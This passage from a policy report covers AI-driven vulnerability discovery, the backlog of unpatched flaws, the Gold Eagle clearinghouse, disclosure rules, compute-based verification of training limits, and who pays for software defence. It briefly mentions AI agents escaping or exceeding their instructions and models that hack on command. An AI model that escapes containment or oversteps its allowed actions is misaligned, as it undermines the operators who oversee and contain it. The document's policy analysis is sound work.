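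A shared threshold would require governments to agree on which abilities are dangerous. 玉渊谭天 argues for one on the grounds that two countries with different definitions of a major risk cannot coordinate their responses to it. Even Chinese experts have not settled on a definition. Gao Wen, who heads the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national AI advisory committee, wants restrictions to target systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Such restrictions would cover OpenAI's escaped agents but not a model that hacks whatever its user tells it to.

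The US threshold for covered frontier models is classified, which is an obstacle to agreements with other states. Officials could share a general description without the benchmark, but then neither side could tell whether the other was applying the threshold in the same way. Publishing the benchmark would create another problem, because a scored hacking test can also be used to train a model to hack.

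Countries that trust each other can cooperate more closely. AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models whose system-level safeguards were off, which required the American developers' cooperation. A similar exchange with China would be unequal. American testers can download China's leading open-weight models without permission, but Chinese testers would need permission to examine Mythos 5 or Astra without safeguards, and the officials who restrict China's access to chips are unlikely to grant it. Bessent told CNBC that American companies' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

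Exchanging advice on containment looks more realistic. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute a substantial share of the near-term risk to how organisations deploy and contain models, and any organisation can improve its containment without owning a frontier model. American agencies have already published their advice on agents that exceed their instructions, so they would lose nothing by discussing it with Chinese officials. If a Chinese laboratory isolated its models better, American companies would also be better protected from the laboratory's mistakes.

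Scientists can agree on some of the facts before governments agree on rules. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advise Bengio and colleagues on the International AI Safety Report. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States. The experts give only technical feedback and do not endorse any policy.

### Verification through computing power

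Chips are the part of AI development most like a missile, because they are physical objects that inspectors can examine. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to do this. Chips in large data centres would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of its training runs. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints from a sample of chips with that record and repeat small parts of the training to check the results. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a secret data centre. Inspectors could then check that developers were keeping to a limit on training without taking the finished model away.

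The method suits very large training runs. A run of 10^26 operations would take about twelve days on 100,000 advanced chips and more than three years on 1,000. The larger cluster draws too much power to hide easily.

Hacking with a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3 would draw about 100 kilowatts. A government could comply with a limit on training and still run thousands of attacks from one room. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, tried to close this gap with a 2025 draft treaty that would require states to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. That would cover the machines for Kimi K3, but also clusters at a great many universities and ordinary companies, and inspectors would have to check them all.

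A limit on training would also have to become stricter over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4.4 × 10^24 in three years, and 1,000 of the same chips could train it in 51 days.

Political support for an agreement is weak in both the United States and China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Gao Wen responded to American calls for a slowdown by saying that development mattered more than anything else. The two countries are also still in dispute over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Beijing objected.

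Inspecting chips could still be useful for future models that are much more dangerous than today's, because it might give each side confidence that the other was not secretly training one. Inspections cannot take back the weights that Chinese companies have already published, and they would not reveal whether an intelligence service was using those weights.

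## From finding flaws to fixing them

A completed repair keeps working even if a restricted model leaks or a government breaks an agreement. Completing one means finding the flaw, confirming that it is real, reporting it to the software's maker, writing a patch and installing it on every affected system. AI models have made finding flaws much faster, but the other four steps still depend heavily on people.

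### The slowest step

Suppose an AI model finds 1,000 flaws a month in a group of programs. Reviewers can confirm and report 300 of them, maintainers can patch 50, and owners install each patch on half of their systems. If the model starts finding 2,000 flaws a month, maintainers still patch only 50. Protection doubles if maintainers patch 100 flaws a month or if owners install each patch on all their systems.

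The backlog of unfixed flaws grows each month by the number found minus the number fixed:

B(t) = B(0) + (F − R) × t

Here F is the number of flaws found per month, R is the number fixed per month and t is the number of months. If 1,000 flaws are found and 50 are fixed each month, a backlog that starts at zero reaches 5,700 after six months, or 5,400 if 100 are fixed each month. Doubling the repairs shrinks the backlog by only about 5%, so its size is a poor measure of danger.

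It matters more which flaws get fixed. If 40 of each month's 1,000 flaws are dangerous and maintainers can tell which ones, 50 patches a month are enough to fix all 40. Maintainers who choose at random would fix two of them on average.

Anthropic is reporting flaws in open-source software faster than maintainers are patching them. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, according to a copy of its totals on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists. By 2 November, the totals on Anthropic's own dashboard had risen to 5,087 and 629 (Anthropic, 2026). That is about 650 reports and 100 patches a month. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At 100 patches a month, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to clear this backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

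In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still inside the 90-day disclosure period, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who repair software were overloaded. The first reason no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39 per cent of those flaws after more than five months. The share could be higher, because Anthropic misses some patches and later found duplicates among its reports.

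Flaws also pile up before maintainers hear of them. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were probably duplicates or already known. Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it and the firms lack capacity.

Sending the reports faster might not help. Maintainers had responded to 91 per cent of them in May but only 71 per cent by November, according to figures in The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 such flaws by then, so the average could cover only those 75.

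Companies that repair their own code don't have to report flaws to an outsider and wait for a volunteer to fix them. Within three weeks of the launch of Claude Security, a scanning tool, Anthropic's customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 flaws. That was more than three times as many as the open-source maintainers had patched by November. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic did not publish the severity of the flaws its customers patched, but it suggests that skilled staff with the authority to change the code matter more at this stage than the strongest model.

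More patches also mean more work for the people who install them. One release by Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, contained over five times as many patches as usual. A hospital has to test such an update before installing it on equipment that must not stop.

### What each figure counts

The published totals differ in size by a factor of several hundred, partly because each one counts something different.

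| Figure | Who counted | What they counted | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000, April to May 2026 | Anthropic and about 50 Glasswing partners | Flaws rated high or critical, mainly in the partners' own software | No total published |
| At least 129,000, April to July 2026 | Some participants | Flaws they had verified | No repair rate published |
| 37,966, up to 2 November 2026 | Anthropic | Possible flaws in open-source software, most of them unreviewed | 629 patched |
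| About 10 per cent disclosed, September 2026 | Patrick Garrity, a security researcher | Share of the flaws Mythos had found | Under 1 per cent fixed |
| 271, April 2026 | Mozilla | Flaws fixed in one version of Firefox | All of them |
| 95 per cent of 88 | Maintainers, in a review by ENISA and CERT-EU | Issues they assessed and confirmed, in 27 projects | The figure measures accuracy only |

Adding these figures would count some flaws twice. Mozilla's 271 may already be part of the 10,000, and several companies that use the same open-source library could each report the same flaw in it. Even one organisation's records can contain duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of its totals fell between October and November because many of the reported findings were duplicates.

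The 629 patches amount to 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported, but 1.7 per cent of the possible flaws its models had found. Garrity's figure of under 1 per cent, from two months earlier, is closer to the second calculation. It fairly describes how little of the models' output had led to a repair. But maintainers had never received reports of most of the possible flaws, so the figure does not mean that they ignored 99 reports out of 100. Anthropic also uses "disclosed" to mean reported privately to the maintainer, whereas many readers would take it to mean published.

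Severity ratings are less reliable than the findings. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6 per cent as real, but only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. If the model also rated the partners' 10,000 flaws and the same share held up, about 6,200 would still count as high or critical. The count also depends heavily on the severity cut-off. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 high or critical.

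The European review by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, supports the view that most reports now describe real flaws. If their 88 issues were a random sample, the true confirmation rate would probably be between 89 and 99 per cent. The sample may not have been random, and issues that maintainers never assessed do not count for or against the reports. Anthropic's outside firms confirmed a similar share, 94.2 per cent, though their total includes real bugs that others had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

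A patch counts in these figures as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if no one has installed it, so they don't show how many systems are safer.

### A report's path through Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 called for. It is supposed to keep participants from scanning the same software twice, check and rank the flaws they find, and help distribute the patches.

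Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to find a flaw in an open-source library that many water companies rely on. She submits a report through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Anyone can use it, and CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* allows anonymous reports. Automated tools then check whether the flaw is real and whether someone else has already reported it. CISA opens a case in VINCE if the report meets its standards for coordinated disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

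The case goes to CERT/CC, a team at the same institute. CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures for decades, and its analysts can contact the library's maintainers and any companies that use it in their products. Officials also described a team of government and industry engineers who would decide which flaws to fix first and work on the repairs. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* adds that Gold Eagle is meant to send confirmed findings to software vendors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The water companies would then have to install the patch.

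Nobody along this path has to act on the report. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, and CISA and the Pentagon help manage it. At the launch, the administration did not say which agency would run it from day to day. It also declined to name the companies taking part, Gold reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026).

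An official said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and checking flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. CISA and the Treasury announced the software for handling AI-generated reports a month later, in mid-August. As of December, the government does not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has handled or how many have led to a patch. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a report like the researcher's would move faster through Gold Eagle than by email to the maintainers.

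Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, had warned about this in the summer. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she recommended measuring repair rates and patching times before and after the clearinghouse launched, because otherwise nobody would know whether it had helped. The advice is sound, although her company advises organisations on such processes and could profit from it.

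She also doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), she said it lacked the funding for a programme of this size. The article warns that reports could wait weeks or months for review. If so, they would queue at Gold Eagle before joining the maintainers' queue.

Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought the concern about checking flaws was somewhat outdated, because organisations had become much better at telling real flaws from false ones. The high confirmation rates support him. The disagreements over severity suggest that ranking flaws is more valuable than checking them, particularly if most are minor and maintainers can fix only a few. The government may know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and a volunteer maintainer cannot find that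 out alone.

A central ranking also has limits. Moussouris points out that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency may each need to install the same patches in a different order. The clearinghouse could rank flaws for maintainers, who write one patch for everyone, and let system owners decide which patches to install first. It could also tell owners what to do while they wait. For example, an owner that cannot update an old industrial controller may still be able to disconnect it from the internet.

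Alex Stamos, now at the security company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in, because private efforts were doing well. The Linux Foundation had started a project called Akrites to coordinate disclosure, Chainguard had started Athena, and IBM and Red Hat sold fixes through Lightwell. He also argued that Congress had already given CISA the task of warning people about flaws, and that the administration should restore the agency's staff and partnerships instead of building something new. His second point seems stronger than his first, because private projects can reach their own members but have no duty to warn a small water company that has never heard of them.

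Companies must also be willing to share what they find. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits when they share threat information, and a senior official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* reports that the law lapsed in September 2025 and that Congress extended it only until September 2026. Companies that doubt the protection will last have a reason not to share their findings.

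Even a well-run clearinghouse would do little about the shortage of people who write and install patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* quotes a security specialist who objected that "coordination does not create the engineers" needed to deploy fixes. Gold Eagle saves maintainers time if it removes duplicate reports and sends a tested patch with each one, but it makes the backlog worse if it passes on more findings without patches.

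### Disclosure deadlines when reports pile up

The usual limit of about 90 days before a flaw is published pressures the software's maker to fix it, and the wait of about 45 days after a patch gives users time to install it.

The economists Arora, Telang and Xu, whose work Commey cites, studied how long to wait before publishing a flaw. They found that without a deadline, vendors patch later than is best for society, so setting one can help. But a deadline helps only if the people fixing the flaws can work faster. If two volunteers receive 60 reports on the same day and can together patch ten flaws a month, they will have fixed 30 when the 90 days run out. Publishing the other 30 would give attackers a list of unpatched flaws.

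Extending the deadline also gives attackers with a similar model more time to find the same flaws. Anthropic partly avoids the choice by timing its reports according to how severe the flaw is and how many reports the maintainer already has. This is considerate, but nobody is under pressure to fix a flaw that Anthropic has not yet reported. If the 90 days start with the report, a flaw could stay secret and unfixed for a year without anyone missing a deadline.

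A better rule for large batches might set a separate deadline for each flaw, with the earliest deadlines for the most dangerous flaws, and extend them only while the maintainer is making progress. The finder could also supply a tested patch. This would save the maintainer some work, though someone who knows the program would still have to check that the patch does not break anything.

All of these arrangements depend on people keeping quiet, and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes several failures in October. Details of a flaw called php2shell leaked a day early. According to the internet company Akamai, a researcher then published a reconstruction before the patch existed, and attacks began before most administrators knew the flaw existed. Researchers were still arguing about how serious it was. Someone also sent a batch of Linux kernel bugs to a public mailing list instead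 of the private security list.

A flaw is hardest to keep secret when many companies have to prepare the same fix. Hackaday also describes a 16-year-old flaw in EDK II, open-source code that nearly every maker of computer firmware builds on. Firmware is the software that starts a machine before its operating system loads. A fix to the shared code has to pass through the firmware companies and the computer makers before an owner can install it. If the finder gives all of them the details in advance, any of them could leak the flaw. Telling only a few lowers that risk, but the others can't start work until the flaw becomes public, when attackers learn of it too.

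### Duties to patch and to report

CISA can order federal civilian agencies to install patches. It keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, and sets a deadline for each. For years it usually allowed about three weeks, but some deadlines are much shorter under its current directive, BOD 26-04.

On Friday 30 October, CISA added two flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure to its catalogue of exploited flaws. The product lets employees reach their company's network from outside. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that agencies had until the following Monday to fix one flaw and until 13 November to fix the other. They also had to look for signs of a break-in, because attackers had used both flaws before Ivanti knew of them, and a patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside. Ivanti's own checking tool did not detect the attackers' activity.

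A directive based on known attacks comes too late for the first victims. Cisco published an advisory on a critical flaw in its Expressway communication products on 21 October. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 20 November, after reports of attacks, and gave agencies until 23 November to fix it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks*. Trent (2026) notes in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that the attackers breached a Russian organisation after someone published a demonstration of the attack. An agency that installed patches only when CISA ordered it to would have left the flaw open for a month.

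Waiting for evidence of attacks still makes sense when agencies cannot install every update. They already miss deadlines for some of the more than 1,600 flaws in the catalogue, and a longer list would make it harder to deal with the urgent ones. BOD 26-04 ranks updates by risk, using four criteria. Moussouris thinks two or three of these are subjective and depend on the organisation, so two agencies could rate the same flaw differently. The directives also do not bind hospitals, banks or water companies. Trump's June order asked CISA to help such organisations get better tools but did not require them to patch anything.

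The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send ENISA and a national response team an early warning within 24 hours of learning of such a flaw, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most of the Act's other duties, including security requirements for new products, apply only from December 2027.

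This duty should help other users of the product learn of an attack sooner. It does little to reduce the backlog, because a manufacturer that knows of 500 unexploited flaws has nothing to report. Requiring manufacturers to report those flaws too would show regulators which companies were falling behind, but regulators would then have to protect a list of unfixed flaws.

### Who holds the unfixed flaws

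Gold Eagle creates such a collection by design. Moussouris asks why anyone would hack a thousand software makers when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". When it launched, officials were still building a system for sharing flaws without leaking them. CISA's record gives some cause for concern. Moussouris notes that keys to some of its cloud accounts had been publicly visible on GitHub for six months.

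Private companies hold similar collections. Anthropic's dashboard shows the public only cryptographic fingerprints of unpublished flaws, but the company and its reviewers need the full details of thousands of them. Spreading these details across several companies limits the damage from one break-in but gives attackers more places to try. A clearinghouse could reduce the danger by storing working attacks separately from other records and deleting the attacks once the patch is out. It could also pass each report straight to the maintainer and keep only enough information to recognise duplicates.

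A government that knows about unfixed flaws may also want to use them. In the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a board with members from intelligence, military and civilian agencies decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. It considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying. The published charter favours disclosure, and each year the board has to reconsider any decision to keep a flaw secret. But the process is a policy that a president can change, the NSA provides its secretariat, and outsiders cannot check individual decisions.

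The worst known failure involved a flaw in Windows that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw after losing control of its tool for exploiting it, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In May, the WannaCry program used the same flaw to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The NSA's secrecy had left Windows users exposed for years, but WannaCry's victims also had two months to install the patch.

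Trump's order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA in setting up the clearinghouse, and the White House text does not forbid agencies from using a reported flaw for spying before the patch is ready. There is no public evidence that any agency has done so. A researcher who suspects it might still report a flaw directly to the maintainer instead, and Gold Eagle would then be unable to rank it. A published rule that agencies may use Gold Eagle's reports only for defence would hardly limit the NSA's work, since the agency can search for flaws itself.

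China's 2021 rules go further in giving the state early knowledge of flaws. They require companies to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, restrict publication before a patch exists, and forbid researchers to share unpublished flaws with anyone abroad except the product's maker. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported a severe flaw in the open-source program Log4j to its maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the government too. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules probably explained Chinese state hackers' increased use of zero-days, though the timing alone does not prove it.

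Keeping a flaw secret may become less useful as AI models improve. RAND researchers studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated in 2017 that outsiders found and published about 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws each year. At that rate, 75 per cent would still be secret after five years. If widely available models raised the rate to 50 per cent, only 3 per cent would still be secret by then. An intelligence agency would quickly lose most of its secret flaws, while hospitals in its own country would remain exposed to anyone who found the same flaws first.

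## Who pays for defence

Paying more programmers would help open-source maintainers keep up with the flaws that AI models find, but most people who benefit from a repair would not have to pay for it.

### Why the market underfunds repair

Suppose a repair takes $1,000 worth of a volunteer maintainer's time and is worth $5 to each of the program's 10,000 users. The users together gain $50,000, but the maintainer, who is also a user, gains only $5. No single user has a reason to pay $1,000 for a $5 benefit, and each can hope that someone else will pay.

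Companies that protect their own systems have a similar problem, because a break-in also harms other people. Suppose a security measure costs c and lowers the chance of a break-in by p. A break-in costs the company L and everyone else E. The company saves money if

p × L > c

but society as a whole gains if

p × (L + E) > c

In a hypothetical case, a $100,000 security measure lowers a company's chance of a break-in by 10 percentage points, and a break-in would cost the company $500,000 and others $2 million. The measure would save the company only $50,000 on average, so the company will not buy it. Society as a whole, including the company, would save $250,000 before the cost of the measure. If the company had to cover a quarter of other people's losses, the measure would pay for itself.

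In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) give examples of cyberattacks that harmed others. After hackers attacked the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, drivers across the American South rushed to buy petrol. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses, although its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom.

Many companies also spend little on security because they don't expect anyone to attack them. Murphy and Stone think this was often reasonable when attacks required scarce, skilled people. An attack with a 10 per cent chance of earning $500 earns $50 on average, which would not pay for a day of an expert's time. But AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. At that price, attacking even small and obscure companies could be profitable.

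### Credits and cash from AI developers

AI developers have mostly offered credits for using their own models. In April 2026 Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, so $100 million would pay for about 5,000 such searches. The $4 million would pay about 27 programmers $150,000 each for a year.

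Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reported in August that the company had donated the $4 million. Anthropic does not appear to have published how much of the $100 million in credits partners have used. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it sets the price of its own models.

In the same announcement, Anthropic launched the Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The fund is for patching flaws, automating scans and repairs, and redesigning programs to resist whole classes of attack. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objects that a project needs maintainers before it can use the credits.

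Cash for open-source security is much scarcer. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Two of its security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, manage the money and help maintainers handle the large number of AI-generated reports. Alpha-Omega had previously made more than 70 grants totalling over $20 million, for work such as security audits and placing experts in projects.

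Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, warned in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem. He thought OpenSSF could help because it had people to support the maintainers. The Atlantic Council recommends similar support for other established programmes, such as the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, instead of creating new ones.

Paying only for finding flaws can also make the problem worse. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes one project that stopped paying for reports of flaws in order to discourage low-quality automated submissions. Paying for tested patches would be more useful.

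OpenAI also offers help. In February 2026 it promised $10 million in credits for cyber defence, and it gives some open-source maintainers free use of its programming tools. Anthropic offers up to 10,000 maintainers a six-month subscription worth about $1,200, according to daily.dev. If all 10,000 places were filled, the subscriptions would be worth about $12 million, but maintainers cannot use them to cover living costs. One way to qualify is to have a project with 5,000 stars on GitHub, which measure popularity better than importance. Both companies also hope that influential programmers will keep using their tools after the free period.

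### OSS Scanner and the infrastructure programme

Projects can benefit from free computing if their maintainers can check the results. With OSS Scanner, which it launched on 8 October, Anthropic scans a project using its strongest models and sends the maintainers an explanation of each suspected flaw, steps to reproduce it and, where possible, a patch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) explains that nobody reviews the reports first, because human checks had slowed Anthropic down, so the maintainers have to check them.

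In a test of an early version, outside experts checked 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical. They judged 85 suitable for coordinated disclosure, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. The invalid rate for such findings is therefore probably below 6 per cent. However, Anthropic admits that the scanner's reports can overstate severity or be wrong about what a program is supposed to protect against, and maintainers have to spend time sorting out these errors.

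A representative of OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software, praised Anthropic's reports, especially those with a working exploit that engineers could use to confirm the flaw immediately. Anthropic says the service is for teams that already keep up with serious, verified reports and have time for more. It does not set a 90-day deadline for unverified findings, and projects can pause the reports. These conditions are sensible, but requiring teams to have spare time excludes the overworked projects that most need help.

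Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports that projects had submitted 116 requests to join OSS Scanner by the time of the announcement. Each project must supply a description and an isolated test environment. The Defender Advantage Fund pays for the scans, so counting OSS Scanner separately from the fund's $35 million would count the same credits twice.

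Anthropic also has a commercial reason to help. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* points out that Anthropic and Google both depend on open-source code, often maintained by volunteers. This gives them a reason to pay for some repairs, but not for everything that other users need.

On the same day, Anthropic launched its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program to put Claude into products that security companies and system integrators supply to power, water and transport operators. Hitachi (2026), a founding partner, says these operators find it hard to shut systems down to install patches. Engineers who know the equipment can help with this in ways that credits cannot. However, in its announcement Hitachi gives no sum for the programme and does not promise free help to operators that cannot afford its services.

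Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Duke Energy and other large US electricity companies also had to wait for Mythos, and received it only in late summer after months of asking Anthropic and the government. They are still testing it and working out how to use it without exposing sensitive information about their networks.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

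Prizes let a government pay for results without choosing the best method in advance. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws so they could score the systems, and gave more points for a working patch than for finding a flaw.

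The prizes came to $29.5 million. Seven small companies received $1 million each to help them compete, and seven semi-finalists won $2 million each. At the final in August 2025, the top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

The finalists' systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, meaning per piece of code to examine rather than per successful repair. This figure excludes the cost of building the systems.

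The competition was meant to produce reusable tools, so the prize money per patch (about $546,000 for each of the 54 patches) is an unfair measure of it. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source and offered another $1.4 million for adapting them to software used in critical infrastructure. Trail of Bits, which came second, also released a version of its system that runs on a laptop.

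The contest therefore gave the public open-source tools as well as a few dozen patches. But a prize does not pay anyone to maintain the winning tools for years afterwards. Someone has to update them, check their output and persuade the maintainers of other projects to accept their patches.

### Government help and smaller agencies

Executive Order 14409 offers help without setting aside new money. In it, Trump told CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. He also told the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes had money for applicants developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. Such grants could pay for finding more flaws, but the order does not mention grants for fixing them.

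The order also expands cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force, a programme that places technical staff in federal agencies, so a rural hospital would benefit only indirectly. All of this depends on funding from Congress.

CISA has fewer people to do this work. Its staff fell from about 3,400 at the start of 2025 to roughly 2,400 by the end of that year. For the 2026 budget year, the administration proposed cutting its funding of roughly $3 billion by about $495 million. In April 2026, CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, although some other agencies did, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

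Local governments lost support too. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program for state, local, tribal and territorial* reports that they were struggling to replace cancelled federal programmes. One was a grant programme that Congress had given $1 billion over four years. Another funded a centre that shares warnings and security services among states and towns. The centre now charges membership fees.

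Anthropic offers these governments $15 million in credits, with up to $100,000 for each smaller applicant, plus training and weekly support from its engineers. If every recipient got the maximum, the credits would cover 150 governments, while the United States has about 90,000 local governments. Anthropic says one state's security team found more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours, but StateScoop does not report how many the state fixed.

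The US Energy Department's Project Armor will spend five years assessing energy sites and improving their physical and computer security. Such upgrades can protect equipment that a software scan cannot fix. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) gives no budget for the project.

European governments have announced more money, though for broader purposes. In January 2026 Britain published a £210 million plan to improve the security of its public services. In 2025 the European Commission opened calls for proposals for €145.5 million of cybersecurity projects, including €30 million for hospitals and other healthcare providers. These figures are budgets and don't show how much work was completed. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency comes closer to meeting maintainers' needs because it pays them directly. By late 2024, it had invested more than €23 million in about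 60 open-source projects.

| Programme | Form of support | What it mainly buys | Who can use it | What is known about spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits; $4 million in cash | AI scans; work by open-source security groups | Selected partners and open-source groups | Anthropic has donated the cash; no total for credits used |
| Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits | Scans, patches and redesigns, including OSS Scanner | Organisations and projects that Anthropic accepts | No total published |
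| Anthropic's local government programme | $15 million in credits, plus training | AI scans and help using them | US state, local, tribal and territorial governments | No total published |
| Linux Foundation grants | $12.5 million in cash | Help with AI-generated reports | Open-source projects | Announced in March 2026; no breakdown of spending |
| AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million in prizes | Automated tools for finding and patching flaws | Anyone able to run them | Contest finished in August 2025 |
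| Executive Order 14409 | No new money in the order | Better access to tools, and more federal staff | Federal agencies and infrastructure operators | Depends on Congress |

### Organisations that cannot install a patch

Free patches do not protect an organisation that doesn't know which software it runs. In March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, published a patch for a serious flaw. Equifax, an American credit agency, patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million people before Equifax noticed 76 days later.

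Equifax had money, security staff and a warning from the US government. Years earlier, its auditors had recommended that it keep an accurate list of its equipment and automate patching, but the company had not finished the work. Murphy and Stone call organizations "trailing-edge" if they depend on old software, have too few security staff or are slow to install patches. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

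AI could help such organisations find forgotten machines and decide which flaws affect them. But someone has to connect the AI to each organisation's unusual mix of systems, test the updates and deal with anything that breaks. Murphy and Stone wrote in August 2025 that producing patches was usually not the bottleneck in security. Anthropic's backlog suggests that producing them is now the bottleneck for many volunteer projects, but hospitals and towns may still find installing them harder.

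A managed service can do that work for many customers at once. If software runs in the cloud, the provider can patch its own servers without waiting for each customer. Murphy and Stone also recommend that governments subsidise or provide security services for small organisations. They focus on audits, but an audit helps only if someone acts on it, as Equifax showed. A subsidy could instead pay a provider to install updates, keep backups and watch for intrusions. But a break-in at a shared provider can affect all its customers.

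Some old equipment has to be replaced because nobody will patch it. After researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL in 2014, users could quickly update their browsers and web servers, but owners of industrial controllers and other devices had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild its software. Owners whose manufacturer had gone out of business never got a patch. A grant for new equipment would help these owners more than another scan for flaws, though replacing a machine that controls a water supply is slow and expensive.

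Rewriting software in a safer language can remove some kinds of flaw before anyone finds them. Languages such as C let a program read or write memory it should not touch, and memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. Murphy and Stone cite a proposal to have AI translate old code into memory-safe languages, but in 2025 they thought AI was still much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. Today's models are better, but a translation error could still stop a program from working or create a different kind of flaw.

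Google's experience with Android suggests that a complete rewrite may be unnecessary. Google wrote more of its new code in memory-safe languages and left much of the old code in place. The share of Android's vulnerabilities that came from memory mistakes fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. This approach suits software still under active development but does not help abandoned programs.

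### Subsidies, liability and a levy

The best objection to subsidies is that they can reward neglect. If the government pays for a company's security after years of underinvestment, its competitors have less reason to pay for their own. Limiting free services to small public bodies, rural hospitals and similar organisations would reduce this problem, because most of them would otherwise buy little protection. A different objection applies to paying open-source maintainers, which saves money for rich companies that use their code, but those companies have had decades to pay the maintainers voluntarily.

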